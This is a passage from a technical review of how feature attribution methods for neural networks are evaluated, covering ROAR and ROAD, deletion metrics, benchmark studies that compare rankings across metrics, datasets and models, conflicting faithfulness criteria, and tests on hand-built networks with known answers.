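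The leak was very large in practice. Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, without pixel values, for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With masks from SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for a network trained on the full images.

Their correction makes the removed pixels hard to spot by filling each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours (1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one) and adding a little noise. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, a program solves for all of them together. When SmoothGrad over Integrated Gradients determined which half of the pixels to replace, retrained networks reached 75.0% accuracy with a fixed colour but 67.5% with this interpolation, so hiding the mask took away useful information.

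The correction changed the ranking of four versions of Integrated Gradients. Rong and colleagues tested removing the most relevant pixels first and removing the least relevant first. When the least relevant pixels are removed first, accuracy should stay high if the map is good.

| Filling and removal order | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed colour, most relevant first | plain | VarGrad | squared SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad |
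| Fixed colour, least relevant first | SmoothGrad | plain | squared SmoothGrad | VarGrad |
| Interpolation, either order | SmoothGrad | plain | squared SmoothGrad | VarGrad |

With the correction, SmoothGrad moved from worst to best when pixels were removed in order of relevance. Unlike Hooker and colleagues' results, the fixed-colour result on CIFAR-10 also ranked plain Integrated Gradients above its squared and VarGrad versions. Only SmoothGrad's last place carried over from their datasets to the fixed-colour result.

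Across eight methods, the rank correlation between the two removal orders rose from −0.01 to 0.61 with retraining and from 0.01 to 0.58 without it. The rankings with and without retraining also became similar, with a correlation of 0.84 when the most relevant pixels were removed first. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped the retraining and called the resulting method ROAD (Remove and Debias). This cut the time to evaluate one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

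The results on Food-101 are less encouraging. Retraining still made little difference to the ranking, but with retraining, the agreement between removal orders improved only from −0.26 to 0.26. Without retraining, which is how ROAD is meant to work, it fell from 0.32 to −0.03. The paper calls this a slight decrease and notes that the methods' curves were often so close that small differences could reorder them. Even so, someone using ROAD to choose a method on Food-101 could end up with a different one by reversing the removal order.

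ROAD does not remove another effect of mask shape. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, ran ROAR with two masks that contain no information about the model, on a dataset of 200 bird species. The retrained network was right 71.0% of the time when they removed half of the pixels at random, but only 28.2% of the time when they removed a random rectangle covering half of the image. Pixels removed at random usually have neighbours left that show much the same thing, while a rectangle can cover the whole bird. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, so some of the advantage of these methods may come from their compact masks.

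Song and colleagues then blurred the maps of several attribution methods and simple controls before running the tests. A Gaussian blur improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the average ROAD score in 78 of 81. A filter that spreads out each local maximum did almost as well. Among the unprocessed maps, smoothness accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed. Grad-CAM's results were inconclusive, probably because its maps are already coarse. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had earlier reported that smoothing its own method's maps on CIFAR-10 brought their ROAR performance close to Grad-CAM's.

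Song and colleagues argue that blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the model, and a better score after blurring must come from something else. The first claim follows from the data processing inequality, but the second doesn't quite follow from the first. If a map consists of a correct signal plus random speckle, blurring can rank the pixels more accurately even though the blurred map contains no more information than the original. The rectangles are stronger evidence because they contain no signal to recover.

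Grad-CAM's good ROAR results could reflect better attributions, smoother maps or both. The same is true of the results in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019), where Grad-CAM also did well and Integrated Gradients badly on CIFAR-10. Song and colleagues recommend reporting a measure of smoothness with every ROAR score. Researchers still use ROAD to support new methods. For example, *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports the best overall ROAD score for its method on three ImageNet classifiers, but a comparison with equally smooth maps would make that result more convincing.

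### Repeated evidence in text

Text often contains redundant evidence. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", either sentence is enough to tell that the review is positive. If a model uses only "great", a faithful map highlights that word, but a model retrained without it can use "liked" instead. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, addressed this by recomputing the scores at every step. Their recursive ROAR masks the top 10% of words, retrains the model, recomputes the scores from the retrained model, masks the next 10%, and so on. Once "great" is masked, a faithful method should highlight "liked", and the next step masks it too.

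They summarise each result as the area between two performance curves, one for masking random words and one for masking the words a method selects, as a share of the largest possible area. With equal steps, this is roughly

$$\frac{\sum_k (r_k - m_k)}{\sum_k (r_k - b)}$$

where $r_k$ is the model's performance after step $k$ of random masking, $m_k$ is its performance when the method chooses the words, and $b$ is its performance with every word masked. A method that does no better than random masking gets 0.

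Madsen and colleagues applied this to the gradient, Gradient times Input, Integrated Gradients and attention weights (the weights a model uses to combine words). They used eight datasets, including film reviews and long medical notes, and two models (an LSTM with attention and RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer). They had no attention scores for RoBERTa because there is no agreed way to combine its many sets of attention weights. No method was consistently the most faithful, and the results depended on both the task and the model. Integrated Gradients took about 50 times as much computation as the gradient, and its results rarely justified the difference.

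The choice of test also affected the result. On medical notes about diabetes, the gradient counted as faithful under recursive ROAR but not under ordinary ROAR. Some of the difference between models on the medical notes could come from the text each model received, because the notes averaged over 2,200 words and RoBERTa received only the first 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). Recursive ROAR also explains a new model at every step, so its score measures how a method performs over a series of models, not how well it explains the first one.

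### A breast MRI classifier

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, studied the replacement value using a vision transformer that classified breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. The model classified 57% of the 116 test scans correctly. They compared seven attribution methods, most of them specific to transformers, and did not include SmoothGrad.

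The deletion test ran in steps of 5%, with four ways of removing a patch. Three replaced the patch with black, white or the darkest value in the scan. The black and white values were outside the range of the scans. The fourth, attention masking, blocks the patch inside the transformer so that the other patches receive nothing from it. The table gives the area under the model's confidence curve for the methods that explain a particular class. GMAR, Grad-SAM and Gradient Attention Rollout combine attention weights with gradients. HiResCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, multiplies activations by gradients at each position instead of averaging the gradients first.

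| Method | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.376 | 0.369 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking depends strongly on the replacement strategy. The numbers support something narrower. Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-CAM took the first two places in every column, HiResCAM came last of the five methods in every column, and the rankings for black and for the darkest value have a correlation of 0.8. The methods that swapped places were nearly tied. (GMAR's place under attention masking is uncertain, since another table in the paper gives 0.445 for the same measurement.)

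The gap between the methods and random scores changed much more. With black patches, the best method beat random scores by 0.009, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. With attention masking, every method clearly beat random scores, the best ones by 0.176. Anyone who tested only with black patches would have concluded that hardly any of these maps were better than guessing.

Poolpol and colleagues prefer attention masking because it removes a patch completely without introducing strange intensities. They also take the larger gaps between methods as a sign that it is more reliable. This second reason is weaker, because a test can also separate methods for reasons unrelated to faithfulness, as happened with the random rectangles. It would be useful to know how a random block of patches scores here.

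Small changes to a method affected the results at least as much as the replacement value did. Attention weights aren't specific to a class, so for a fairer comparison Poolpol and colleagues made versions of the gradient-based methods that average the maps over all three classes and use absolute gradients. Grad-CAM's deletion area under attention masking rose from 0.336 to 0.475, which moved it from joint first among the class-specific methods to last among the class-independent versions. HiResCAM's rose only from 0.417 to 0.421.

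Poolpol and colleagues recommend using attention masking for vision transformers and comparing methods that explain a specific class separately from those that don't. They also want researchers to test maps quantitatively before clinicians interpret them, because most of the class-specific maps highlighted the lesion in malignant scans but had quite different scores. The model's low accuracy does not invalidate the test, since a faithful map should describe even a weak classifier correctly. However, Poolpol and colleagues leave open whether the same methods would score best on a more accurate model.

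## Benchmarks that vary the metric, the dataset and the model

Several large benchmarks test the same attribution methods with many metrics, datasets and networks and compare the resulting rankings. They are the best evidence on how often a ranking stays the same when the metric, dataset or network changes.

### Measuring the reliability of a metric

A metric that gives inconsistent results cannot support a ranking. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) uses three measures of consistency from psychometrics, the study of psychological tests. In its analogy, the network is the person taking the tests, each attribution method is a test, and each image is a rater who marks the tests.

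They used one network, which classified 86% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and all 10,000 of those images. The methods were the absolute gradient, Gradient times Input, deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of LRP) and DeepSHAP (a fast estimate of Shapley values), with an edge detector as a control. Two of the metrics were deletion tests summarised by the area over the curve:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\big[f(x^{(0)})-f(x^{(k)})\big]$$

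Here $f$ is the probability of the predicted class and $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ pixels have been replaced, up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels. A high value is good when the most relevant pixels are replaced first, and a low value is good when the least relevant are replaced first. The third metric, which they call faithfulness, replaces one pixel at a time and computes Pearson's correlation between the pixels' scores and the drops in output. They ran every metric with the mean colour and with random colours as replacement values.

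Inter-rater reliability is whether a metric ranks the methods in the same order on every image. The measure is Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the images' rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. With complete rankings and many images, $\alpha$ is almost exactly the average Spearman correlation between the rankings of two randomly chosen images. These are the values without the edge detector, with 100 pixels removed in the deletion tests:

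| Metric | Mean colour | Random colours |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion, most relevant first | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Deletion, least relevant first | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Faithfulness | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Including the edge detector raised the highest value to 0.48, well below the 0.65 that researchers often require. Tomsett and colleagues conclude that the metrics won't rank maps consistently on new images. That is right for a single image, but average rankings are much more reliable. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of an average over $n$ raters as $n\alpha/(1+(n-1)\alpha)$. Treating each image as a rater, even an $\alpha$ of 0.04 gives 0.998 for 10,000 images. A benchmark can therefore predict the average ranking on another large sample from the same dataset very well, while providing little information about which method is best for a single image.

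Inter-method reliability measures whether the scores of different methods rise and fall together from image to image. The average Spearman correlation between pairs of methods was 0.47 to 0.67 for deletion with the most relevant pixels first, and 0.13 to 0.18 for faithfulness, again without the edge detector. Although high values are supposed to be good, they can partly reflect how fragile the network's predictions are. If its confidence in an image collapses whichever pixels change, every method gets a high deletion score on that image.

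Internal consistency means that different metrics agree about the same method's maps. The table gives some of the Spearman correlations across images, with the mean colour as the replacement value unless stated otherwise.

| Metrics compared | Absolute gradient | Gradient times Input | DeepSHAP | Deep Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness and deletion, most relevant first | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
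| Faithfulness and deletion, least relevant first | −0.11 | −0.14 | −0.09 | −0.22 |
| The two deletion orders | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.16 |
| Deletion, most relevant first, mean and random colours | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.58 |

A low score is good when the least relevant pixels are perturbed first, so the negative values in the second row indicate weak agreement, although Tomsett and colleagues present them as further evidence of inconsistency. The 0.77 for DeepSHAP in the third row indicates strong disagreement, because its maps tended to do worst in one order on the images where they did best in the other. Fragile predictions would also produce this pattern.

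The average ranking also depended on the deletion order. When the most relevant pixels were deleted first, Gradient times Input ranked highest if the mean colour replaced them, and DeepSHAP ranked highest if random colours did. When the least relevant pixels were deleted first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best and Gradient times Input came last, whichever colours were used. The edge detector does well in this order because it gives low scores to large patches of even colour, and painting over those patches removes little information that the classifier uses.

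Signed scores explain another part of the reversal. Gradient times Input and DeepSHAP give negative scores to pixels that count against the class, and the second removal order starts with these pixels. Removing them should raise the output, but the network was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, so the output could hardly rise. Both methods did worse than a random order over all images, but better than random on the 1,600 images with a confidence of 0.8 or less.

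### Fourteen metrics and three dummy methods

Tomsett and colleagues warn that their numbers come from one model and dataset. Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, repeated the comparison of metrics on a larger scale. They explained the predictions of ResNet-50 and VGG-16 on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and those of another ResNet-50 on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images. The nine methods included SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation, RISE, Grad-CAM and several Grad-CAM variants. They also tested three dummy methods: random numbers, an edge detector and a fixed bright blob in the centre of the image.

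They averaged each metric's scores over the images to get one number per method, then compared the metrics using Kendall's rank correlation. Twelve methods make 66 pairs, so a correlation of 0.9 means two metrics order about three pairs differently. They treated metrics that correlated above 0.9 with each other as potentially redundant.

| Pair of metrics | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, VGG-16 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 |
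|---|---|---|---|
| Sparseness and complexity (how concentrated the map is) | 0.97 | 1.0 | 0.94 |
| Average and maximum change of the map under small input noise | 0.91 | 1.0 | 0.88 |
| Change of the map under random weights and under a different class | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.53 |

Among the six faithfulness metrics, no pair was significantly correlated in all three settings. The closest pair was two metrics that correlate attribution scores with drops in the model's output. Their correlations with each other were 0.82 and 0.73 on ImageNet, but they were not significantly correlated on CIFAR-10.

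The replacement value mattered for most of these metrics. Correlations between rankings under different replacement values stayed below 0.9 for every metric except a version of deletion that removes square patches, for which they stayed above 0.85. For pixel-by-pixel deletion, some were below 0.2. The replacement value also affected how the metrics related to each other. The correlation between pixel deletion and a test of whether the output rises steadily as features return was −0.67 with white pixels and −0.01 with one of the random fillings, so a finding that two metrics conflict may hold only for one replacement value.

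Most worryingly, none of the faithfulness metrics ranked all three dummy methods near the bottom in every setting. Both versions of deletion ranked the random map highly on ResNet-50, and the test of steady rises ranked the central blob first or last depending on the dataset. The random map probably did well because scattered replaced pixels disrupt a network trained only on intact images. They do much less damage after retraining, so the same map can do well in a deletion test and badly in ROAR.

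Stassin and colleagues suggest using their faithfulness metrics only to compare methods with similar-looking maps, such as two gradient methods. That would avoid some of the unfairness of comparing scattered maps with compact ones, but it would also rule out comparing SmoothGrad with Grad-CAM, which many users want to do. No method consistently ranked near the top. On VGG-16, all the real methods had nearly the same average rank for faithfulness, and in the other two settings the order varied from metric to metric.

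### Changing the dataset and the network

In *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024) computed 14 metrics on eight image datasets of different sizes and found that results on one dataset often did not hold on another. The result of the weight randomisation test, which many papers cite as a fixed property of a method, also varied between datasets. DeepSHAP has a stronger theoretical basis than DeepLIFT and takes more computation, but it did not reliably perform better.

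Gevaert and colleagues mask at most 15% of the pixels in their deletion tests to keep the images closer to the training data. They left out ROAR because it tests retrained networks instead of the original model. They also adapted Sensitivity-n, which removes random sets of $n$ pixels and correlates each drop in output with the removed pixels' total attribution score. On large images, their version removes whole segments, which gives a clearer signal, presumably because a few random pixels out of tens of thousands hardly affect the output. They advise users to rerun the metrics for each new application.

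In the 2024 benchmark *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, Duan, Li and colleagues kept the metric nearly fixed and varied the network and the dataset. They ran a deletion test on eight methods: the gradient, Gradient times Input, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation, DeepLIFT, LRP, Guided Grad-CAM and deconvolution (a relative of guided backpropagation). They used 13 combinations of six convolutional networks and four datasets (satellite images, dishes, ImageNet and scenes), and tested each combination in both deletion orders, for a total of 26 test cases.

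They counted a Spearman correlation above 0.8 between two rankings as strong.

| What changed | Comparisons | Strong correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 18 | 2 |
| Dataset | 18 | 5 |
| Order of removal | 9 | 0 |

The rankings of individual methods changed a lot across datasets and models. Guided backpropagation did very well on ImageNet with VGG-19 but came third from last on dishes with the same architecture. LRP came last on ImageNet with Inception-v4 but did much better with ResNet-18 and VGG-19.

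The threshold is demanding for eight methods, though. If the methods in first and fourth place swap and the other six stay put, the squared rank differences add up to 18 and

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\times 18}{8\times 63} = 0.79$$

which does not count as strong. Many of the remaining comparisons were moderate, between 0.6 and 0.8, so the counts show that rankings often change in ways that affect which method a user would pick, but not that they are unrelated.

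ROAD, the correction that hides the shape of the removed region, did not solve the problem. Duan and colleagues tried it on four of their cases, and none of the six correlations between those cases was strong. Two of the six compared the removal orders on a single network and dataset, where ROAD was meant to restore agreement. The other four changed both the network and the dataset, so they cannot show which change reduced agreement more.

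For a ResNet-18 trained on satellite images, the ranking of attribution methods after 200 epochs (passes through the training data) differed only slightly from the rankings after 100 and 150, and somewhat more from the one after 50. A developer can therefore probably keep using a ranking while training the same network further. This is weak evidence about a second run from new random weights, because successive checkpoints of one run share most of what the network has learned.

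### Combining many rankings into one

Duan and colleagues respond to the inconsistency by pooling the 26 rankings. For each pair of methods $p$ and $q$, they count the share of cases $P_{pq}$ in which $p$ did better, and they look for scores $\kappa$ that satisfy

$$\kappa_p-\kappa_q = \log\frac{P_{pq}}{1-P_{pq}}$$

If $p$ beats another method in three quarters of the cases, its score should be about 1.1 higher. Eight methods give 28 such equations, and in general the scores can satisfy them only approximately. When one method beats another in every case, the log-odds would be infinite, so a finite value must replace them.

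| Method | Pooled score |
|---|---|
| Gradient times Input | 2.32 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.07 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.08 |
| Input gradient | −0.05 |
| LRP | −0.22 |
| Guided backpropagation | −0.26 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | −0.97 |
| Deconvolution | −3.97 |

The gap of 0.25 between the first two methods corresponds to a win rate of about 56%, or 15 of 26 cases, which is close to chance. The three methods in the middle are just as hard to separate. The gap of 2.37 between Gradient times Input and the plain gradient corresponds to a win rate of about 91%.

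Pooling works well if each case is a noisy measurement of the same ranking of methods, but less well if the ranking really differs between settings. Suppose method A beats method B in every comparison on photographs and loses every one on satellite images, with as many cases of each. Their pooled scores are equal, although A is the better choice for photographs.

Pooling also cannot remove a bias that all the cases share. Duan and colleagues hope that a wide range of cases will partly offset the effect of unnatural, altered images. But every case used the same kind of deletion test, which can favour methods that measure contributions, as the three winners do. Their lead may therefore come partly from the choice of test, and testing more networks and datasets in the same way would not show whether it does.

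*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, by Klein, Lüth and colleagues, also varies the metrics. Its benchmark, LATEC, has 17 attribution methods and 20 metrics, of which 11 measure faithfulness, 6 measure robustness to small changes and 3 measure the complexity of the map. It uses three datasets and three model architectures, including one transformer, for each of three data types: images, 3D volumes and point clouds. Some methods don't work on every data type, which leaves 7,560 combinations of method, metric, dataset and architecture.

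For each method, they measured how much its rank varied between metrics. On images, the standard deviation for faithfulness was 3.35 places on ResNet-50 and 3.31 on EfficientNet. Ranking the 14 methods at random would give about 4.0, so the faithfulness metrics agreed only slightly more than they would by chance. The standard deviation was 3.45 on the vision transformer, where three extra attention-based methods apply. Ranking 17 methods at random would give about 4.9, so relative to chance the metrics agreed somewhat better on the transformer. The average was 3.25 on retinal scans and 3.43 on both ImageNet and satellite images. The metrics disagreed about as much on medical images as on photographs, but the methods that ranked highest may have differed.

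How much the metrics agreed depended more on the method. Klein and colleagues tested whether each method's ranks varied less across metrics than random ranks would, at a 10% significance level, in nine combinations of image dataset and network. For faithfulness, Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many reference inputs from real data, passed in all nine. KernelSHAP passed in seven, Integrated Gradients in three, Gradient times Input in two and occlusion in none. The faithfulness rank of Gradient times Input, which came first in Duan and colleagues' pooled ranking, therefore depends heavily on the metric. Passing the test does not show that a method is good, because a method that every metric ranked last would also pass.

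Klein and colleagues warn against the common practice of computing a few metrics, rescaling the scores and reporting the mean. Here is a made-up example with three methods. Higher is better for each metric, and the third metric has no lower limit.

| Method | Metric 1 | Metric 2 | Metric 3 | Mean of rescaled scores | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | −50 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | −2 | 0.74 | 2.00 |
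| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | −1 | 0.33 | 2.33 |

Rescaling each metric to run from 0 to 1 makes B the winner, because A's extreme score on the third metric pushes B's rescaled score on that metric up to 0.98. Using ranks instead makes A the winner. With only three metrics, dropping any one could also change the result.

They instead take each method's median score over all the datasets and networks for each metric, rank the methods on that metric, and then compare the ranks across metrics. Expected Gradients, which none of the 18 earlier studies they reviewed had examined, did best overall. This approach protects against extreme scores and unusual scales, but the choice of metrics still matters. About half of the 11 faithfulness metrics are versions of the deletion test, so methods that do well on that test benefit several times in the overall ranking. Taking the median over datasets and networks also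 hides the variation between settings that Duan and colleagues found.

| Benchmark | What varied | What stayed fixed | Methods near the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomsett and colleagues | metric, replacement value | network, dataset | none in both deletion orders |
| Stassin and colleagues | metric, replacement value, two datasets, two architectures | image classification | none for faithfulness |
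| Gevaert and colleagues | metric, eight datasets | image classification | depends on the dataset |
| Duan and colleagues | six networks, four datasets, removal order | deletion test | Gradient times Input and Integrated Gradients, after pooling |
| Klein and colleagues | 20 metrics, nine datasets, nine architectures | methods' settings within each dataset | Expected Gradients, after pooling |

These benchmarks contain little about SmoothGrad. Tomsett and colleagues and Duan and colleagues did not test it, and Klein and colleagues tried it only in a side experiment, where it made maps more concentrated but did not substantially improve faithfulness or robustness. Klein and colleagues describe this result as contrary to Hooker and colleagues, but the gains in that study came from squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad. The two studies agree that the averaging in plain SmoothGrad does not make the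 scores more faithful.

### Criteria that conflict by definition

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that much of the conflict would remain even if every metric were free of measurement error. They start from three criteria. Let $s$ be the model's score for the output that needs explaining and $\phi$ the vector of attribution scores. Infidelity measures how badly the attributions predict the effect of a random change $I$ to the input:

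$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi^\top I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

The other two criteria judge a set $R$ of selected features, such as the two with the highest scores. If $x^R$ is the input with only those features left and $x^{\setminus R}$ is the input without them, then

$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x)-s(x^R), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R})$$

Infidelity and sufficiency should be low, and comprehensiveness should be high.

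Suppose a model gives a film review a score of 0.9 if it contains "great" or "liked", and 0.5 if it contains neither. For a review with both words, "great" alone has a sufficiency of 0, which is perfect, and a comprehensiveness of 0, which is the worst possible for this model. If the model instead needs both words to reach 0.9, both scores are 0.4, so "great" is as comprehensive as possible but not sufficient.

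Shanklin and colleagues construct a function of four features for which a different explanation is best under each criterion. The full input scores 20. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Keeping only two features gives a score of 1 for the first and second, 7 for the second and third, 6 for the third and fourth, and 5 for the first and fourth.

| Attribution scores | Top two features | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
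|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | first, second | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | second, third | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | third, fourth | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The first explanation exactly predicts what happens when one feature changes. But the first two features alone score only 1, while the last two score 6 without them. The criteria use different outputs of the same function, so more careful measurement could not make them agree. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) reports a similar conflict on tabular data, where an explanation can be faithful by one metric and unfaithful by another.

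Shanklin and colleagues describe eight criteria in terms of three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good response from the model, and how to combine the comparisons. They regard faithfulness as a shared but incomplete requirement. An explanation should make a true claim about the model, but a list of scores could mean "these features are enough", "the output depends on these features" or "this is how far the output falls if you change them". Users have to decide which claim is meant before choosing a metric, and the paper looks for reasons for that decision in the explanation's form, the rules that govern it and its purpose.

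Shanklin and colleagues use the example of the notice that an American lender must send after refusing credit, stating the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed selecting the reasons with the highest Shapley values relative to an approved applicant. Shanklin and colleagues think the comparison should be with an applicant who only just qualified, because the notice should explain why this application fell short. An official example in the regulations uses a similar comparison.

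The choice is harder when features interact. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 to each feature in the interacting pair, so a notice with two reasons names missed payments and inquiries, even though correcting either feature in the pair would help this applicant most. A rule based on changing one factor at a time would work here but fail when either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting only one would then change nothing, so the rule would list neither as a reason. The paper leaves the choice of rule open and does not estimate how often such interactions cause the disagreements in image benchmarks.

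### Noisy metrics or different properties

Noise could explain the disagreement between metrics on single images, where Tomsett and colleagues found very low agreement, but it doesn't explain the disagreement between averages. Using more images would reduce disagreement caused by noise, yet the two deletion orders produced nearly opposite rankings even though their confidence intervals over 10,000 images were extremely narrow. The stable rankings late in training also suggest that noise isn't the cause, since a very noisy test would have reshuffled the methods at every checkpoint.

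Systematic disagreement could mean that the metrics measure different properties, as both Tomsett and colleagues and Gevaert and colleagues conclude. Shanklin and colleagues prove by example that this can happen among reasonable criteria. But some of the properties have nothing to do with the model. An edge detector did very well in one deletion order and a random map did well in another test, so the scores depend at least partly on the pattern of the removed pixels. High agreement between metrics would not show that they measure something about the model either. The metrics that agreed best in both Stassin and colleagues' and Klein and colleagues' benchmarks measure how concentrated a map is, which anyone can compute without the model.

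A user can partly separate these causes on their own data. Repeating the test on a second sample of images shows how much of the ranking is noise. Scoring the output of an edge detector and random maps, some scattered and some smooth, shows whether a metric gives high scores to patterns that carry no information about the model. If two metrics pass both checks and still disagree, the user probably has to decide which claim the map is meant to support.

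A consistent metric may still measure the wrong thing. Tomsett and colleagues point out that checking this would require saliency maps known to be correct. They tried to create some from images generated by simple rules, but succeeded only for very simple models, and the results did not carry over to the more complex networks and datasets.

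## Tests in which the right answer is known

Tomsett and colleagues lacked correct saliency maps because nobody knows exactly which pixels a trained network uses. Researchers work around this in three ways. They can build a small model by hand, so they know its rule. They can plant a feature in the training data and arrange the labels so that an accurate model must rely on it. Or they can ask specialists to outline the relevant area, such as the diseased part of a scan.

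A specialist's outline shows where the disease is, but the model may rely on something else. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a cancer centre that prints a small timestamp on its X-rays. A network trained on images from this centre and a general hospital could learn to predict cancer from the timestamp. A map that highlighted the tumour would match the outline but misrepresent what the network used. Agreement with specialists therefore shows only that a map is plausible, unless other evidence shows that the model relies on the area they marked.

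### Networks built by hand

In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) set the weights of four small recurrent networks by hand. One decides whether a string has more a's than b's by raising a counter for each a and lowering it for each b. Two others decide whether a string contains any of the pairs ab, bc, cd or dc, where the second letter can come anywhere after the first. One of these two keeps counts, and the other simulates an automaton that stores only its current state and the latest letter. The fourth network predicts which closing bracket must come next in a string such as "[([]". All four solve their tasks perfectly.

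| Network | Input gradient | Gradient times Input | Integrated Gradients | Occlusion | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More a's than b's | always 0 | correct | correct | right signs, uneven sizes | 0 for openings with equal numbers of a's and b's |
| Letter pairs, counters | favours late letters | mostly correct | mostly correct | mostly correct | misses the first letter of a pair |
| Letter pairs, automaton | last letter only | last letter only | erratic | erratic at first sight | last letter only |
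| Brackets | always 0 | always 0 | always 0 | inconsistent | finds the matching bracket, often with others |

The zeros in the bottom row come from saturation. The activation functions in the bracket network are so far into their flat parts that every gradient is practically 0. The input gradient's zeros in the top row come instead from adding gradients that cancel. The network takes each letter as two numbers, one for "a" and one for "b", whose gradients are equal and opposite, so Hao's sum is 0 for every letter. Adding absolute values would have given every letter the same positive score, so this failure comes as much from how the gradients are combined as from the gradients themselves.

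The two networks for letter pairs give the same answer for every string, so they are a good test of whether results transfer from one model to another. Hao repeatedly removed the highest-scoring letter and recomputed the scores until no pair was left. The table gives the average share of the string removed, so lower is better.

| Method | Counters | Automaton |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 47.5% | 94.9% |
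| Occlusion | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| LRP | 64.3% | 96.0% |
| Gradient times Input | 65.7% | 96.0% |
| Input gradient | 97.8% | 96.0% |
| Random order | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Best possible order | 42.7% | 42.7% |

Integrated Gradients is nearly optimal on one network and hardly better than random on the other. A user who saw only the networks' answers could not tell which network they had.

The automaton also shows how a reference input can produce misleading scores. Occlusion replaces a letter with zeros, which reset this network to its starting state, so hiding one letter also erases the effect of everything before it. The occlusion score correctly describes the effect of that replacement, but this is not what most users want to know about the letter.

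Even when the rule is fully known, the correct scores may be unclear. In "aacb", either a forms a pair with the b. Removing just one a doesn't change the output, so occlusion on the counter network gives both a's a score of 0. Hao expected both to get credit because both belong to a pair. The zeros are correct if a score should measure whether removing that letter alone changes the output. Shanklin and colleagues describe this kind of ambiguity.

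Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, test one behaviour at a time, as programmers do with unit tests. Each test pairs an artificial dataset with a network whose weights are set by hand to produce that behaviour. In one test, a feature cancels the effect of another, as a fever-reducing drug makes a normal temperature less reassuring. In another, the value 0 carries information, as a heart rate of 0 does. The researchers also trained ordinary networks on the same data. The table gives the mean squared difference between the attribution scores and the expected scores, for hand-built networks unless stated otherwise.

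| Method | Cancelling features | Cancelling features, trained network | Interacting features | Meaningful zero | Logical OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times Input | 0.175 | 0.108 | 0 | 11.9 | 3.29 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.175 | 0.061 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley values by sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.073 | 0 | 0.010 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 | 0.128 | 0 | 0.352 |
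| LIME, no penalty | 0.179 | 0.253 | 0.099 | 0 | 0.064 |

All six methods were correct on a plain weighted sum, but none was correct on every test. Gradient times Input always gives an input of 0 an attribution of 0, so it misses zeros that matter, such as the pixels of a black ball when black is encoded as 0. On the hand-built network with cancelling features, the gradient methods do poorly because the cancellation sets the hidden gradients to 0. Sampled Shapley values can detect the cancelling features because they are computed from many combinations of inputs.

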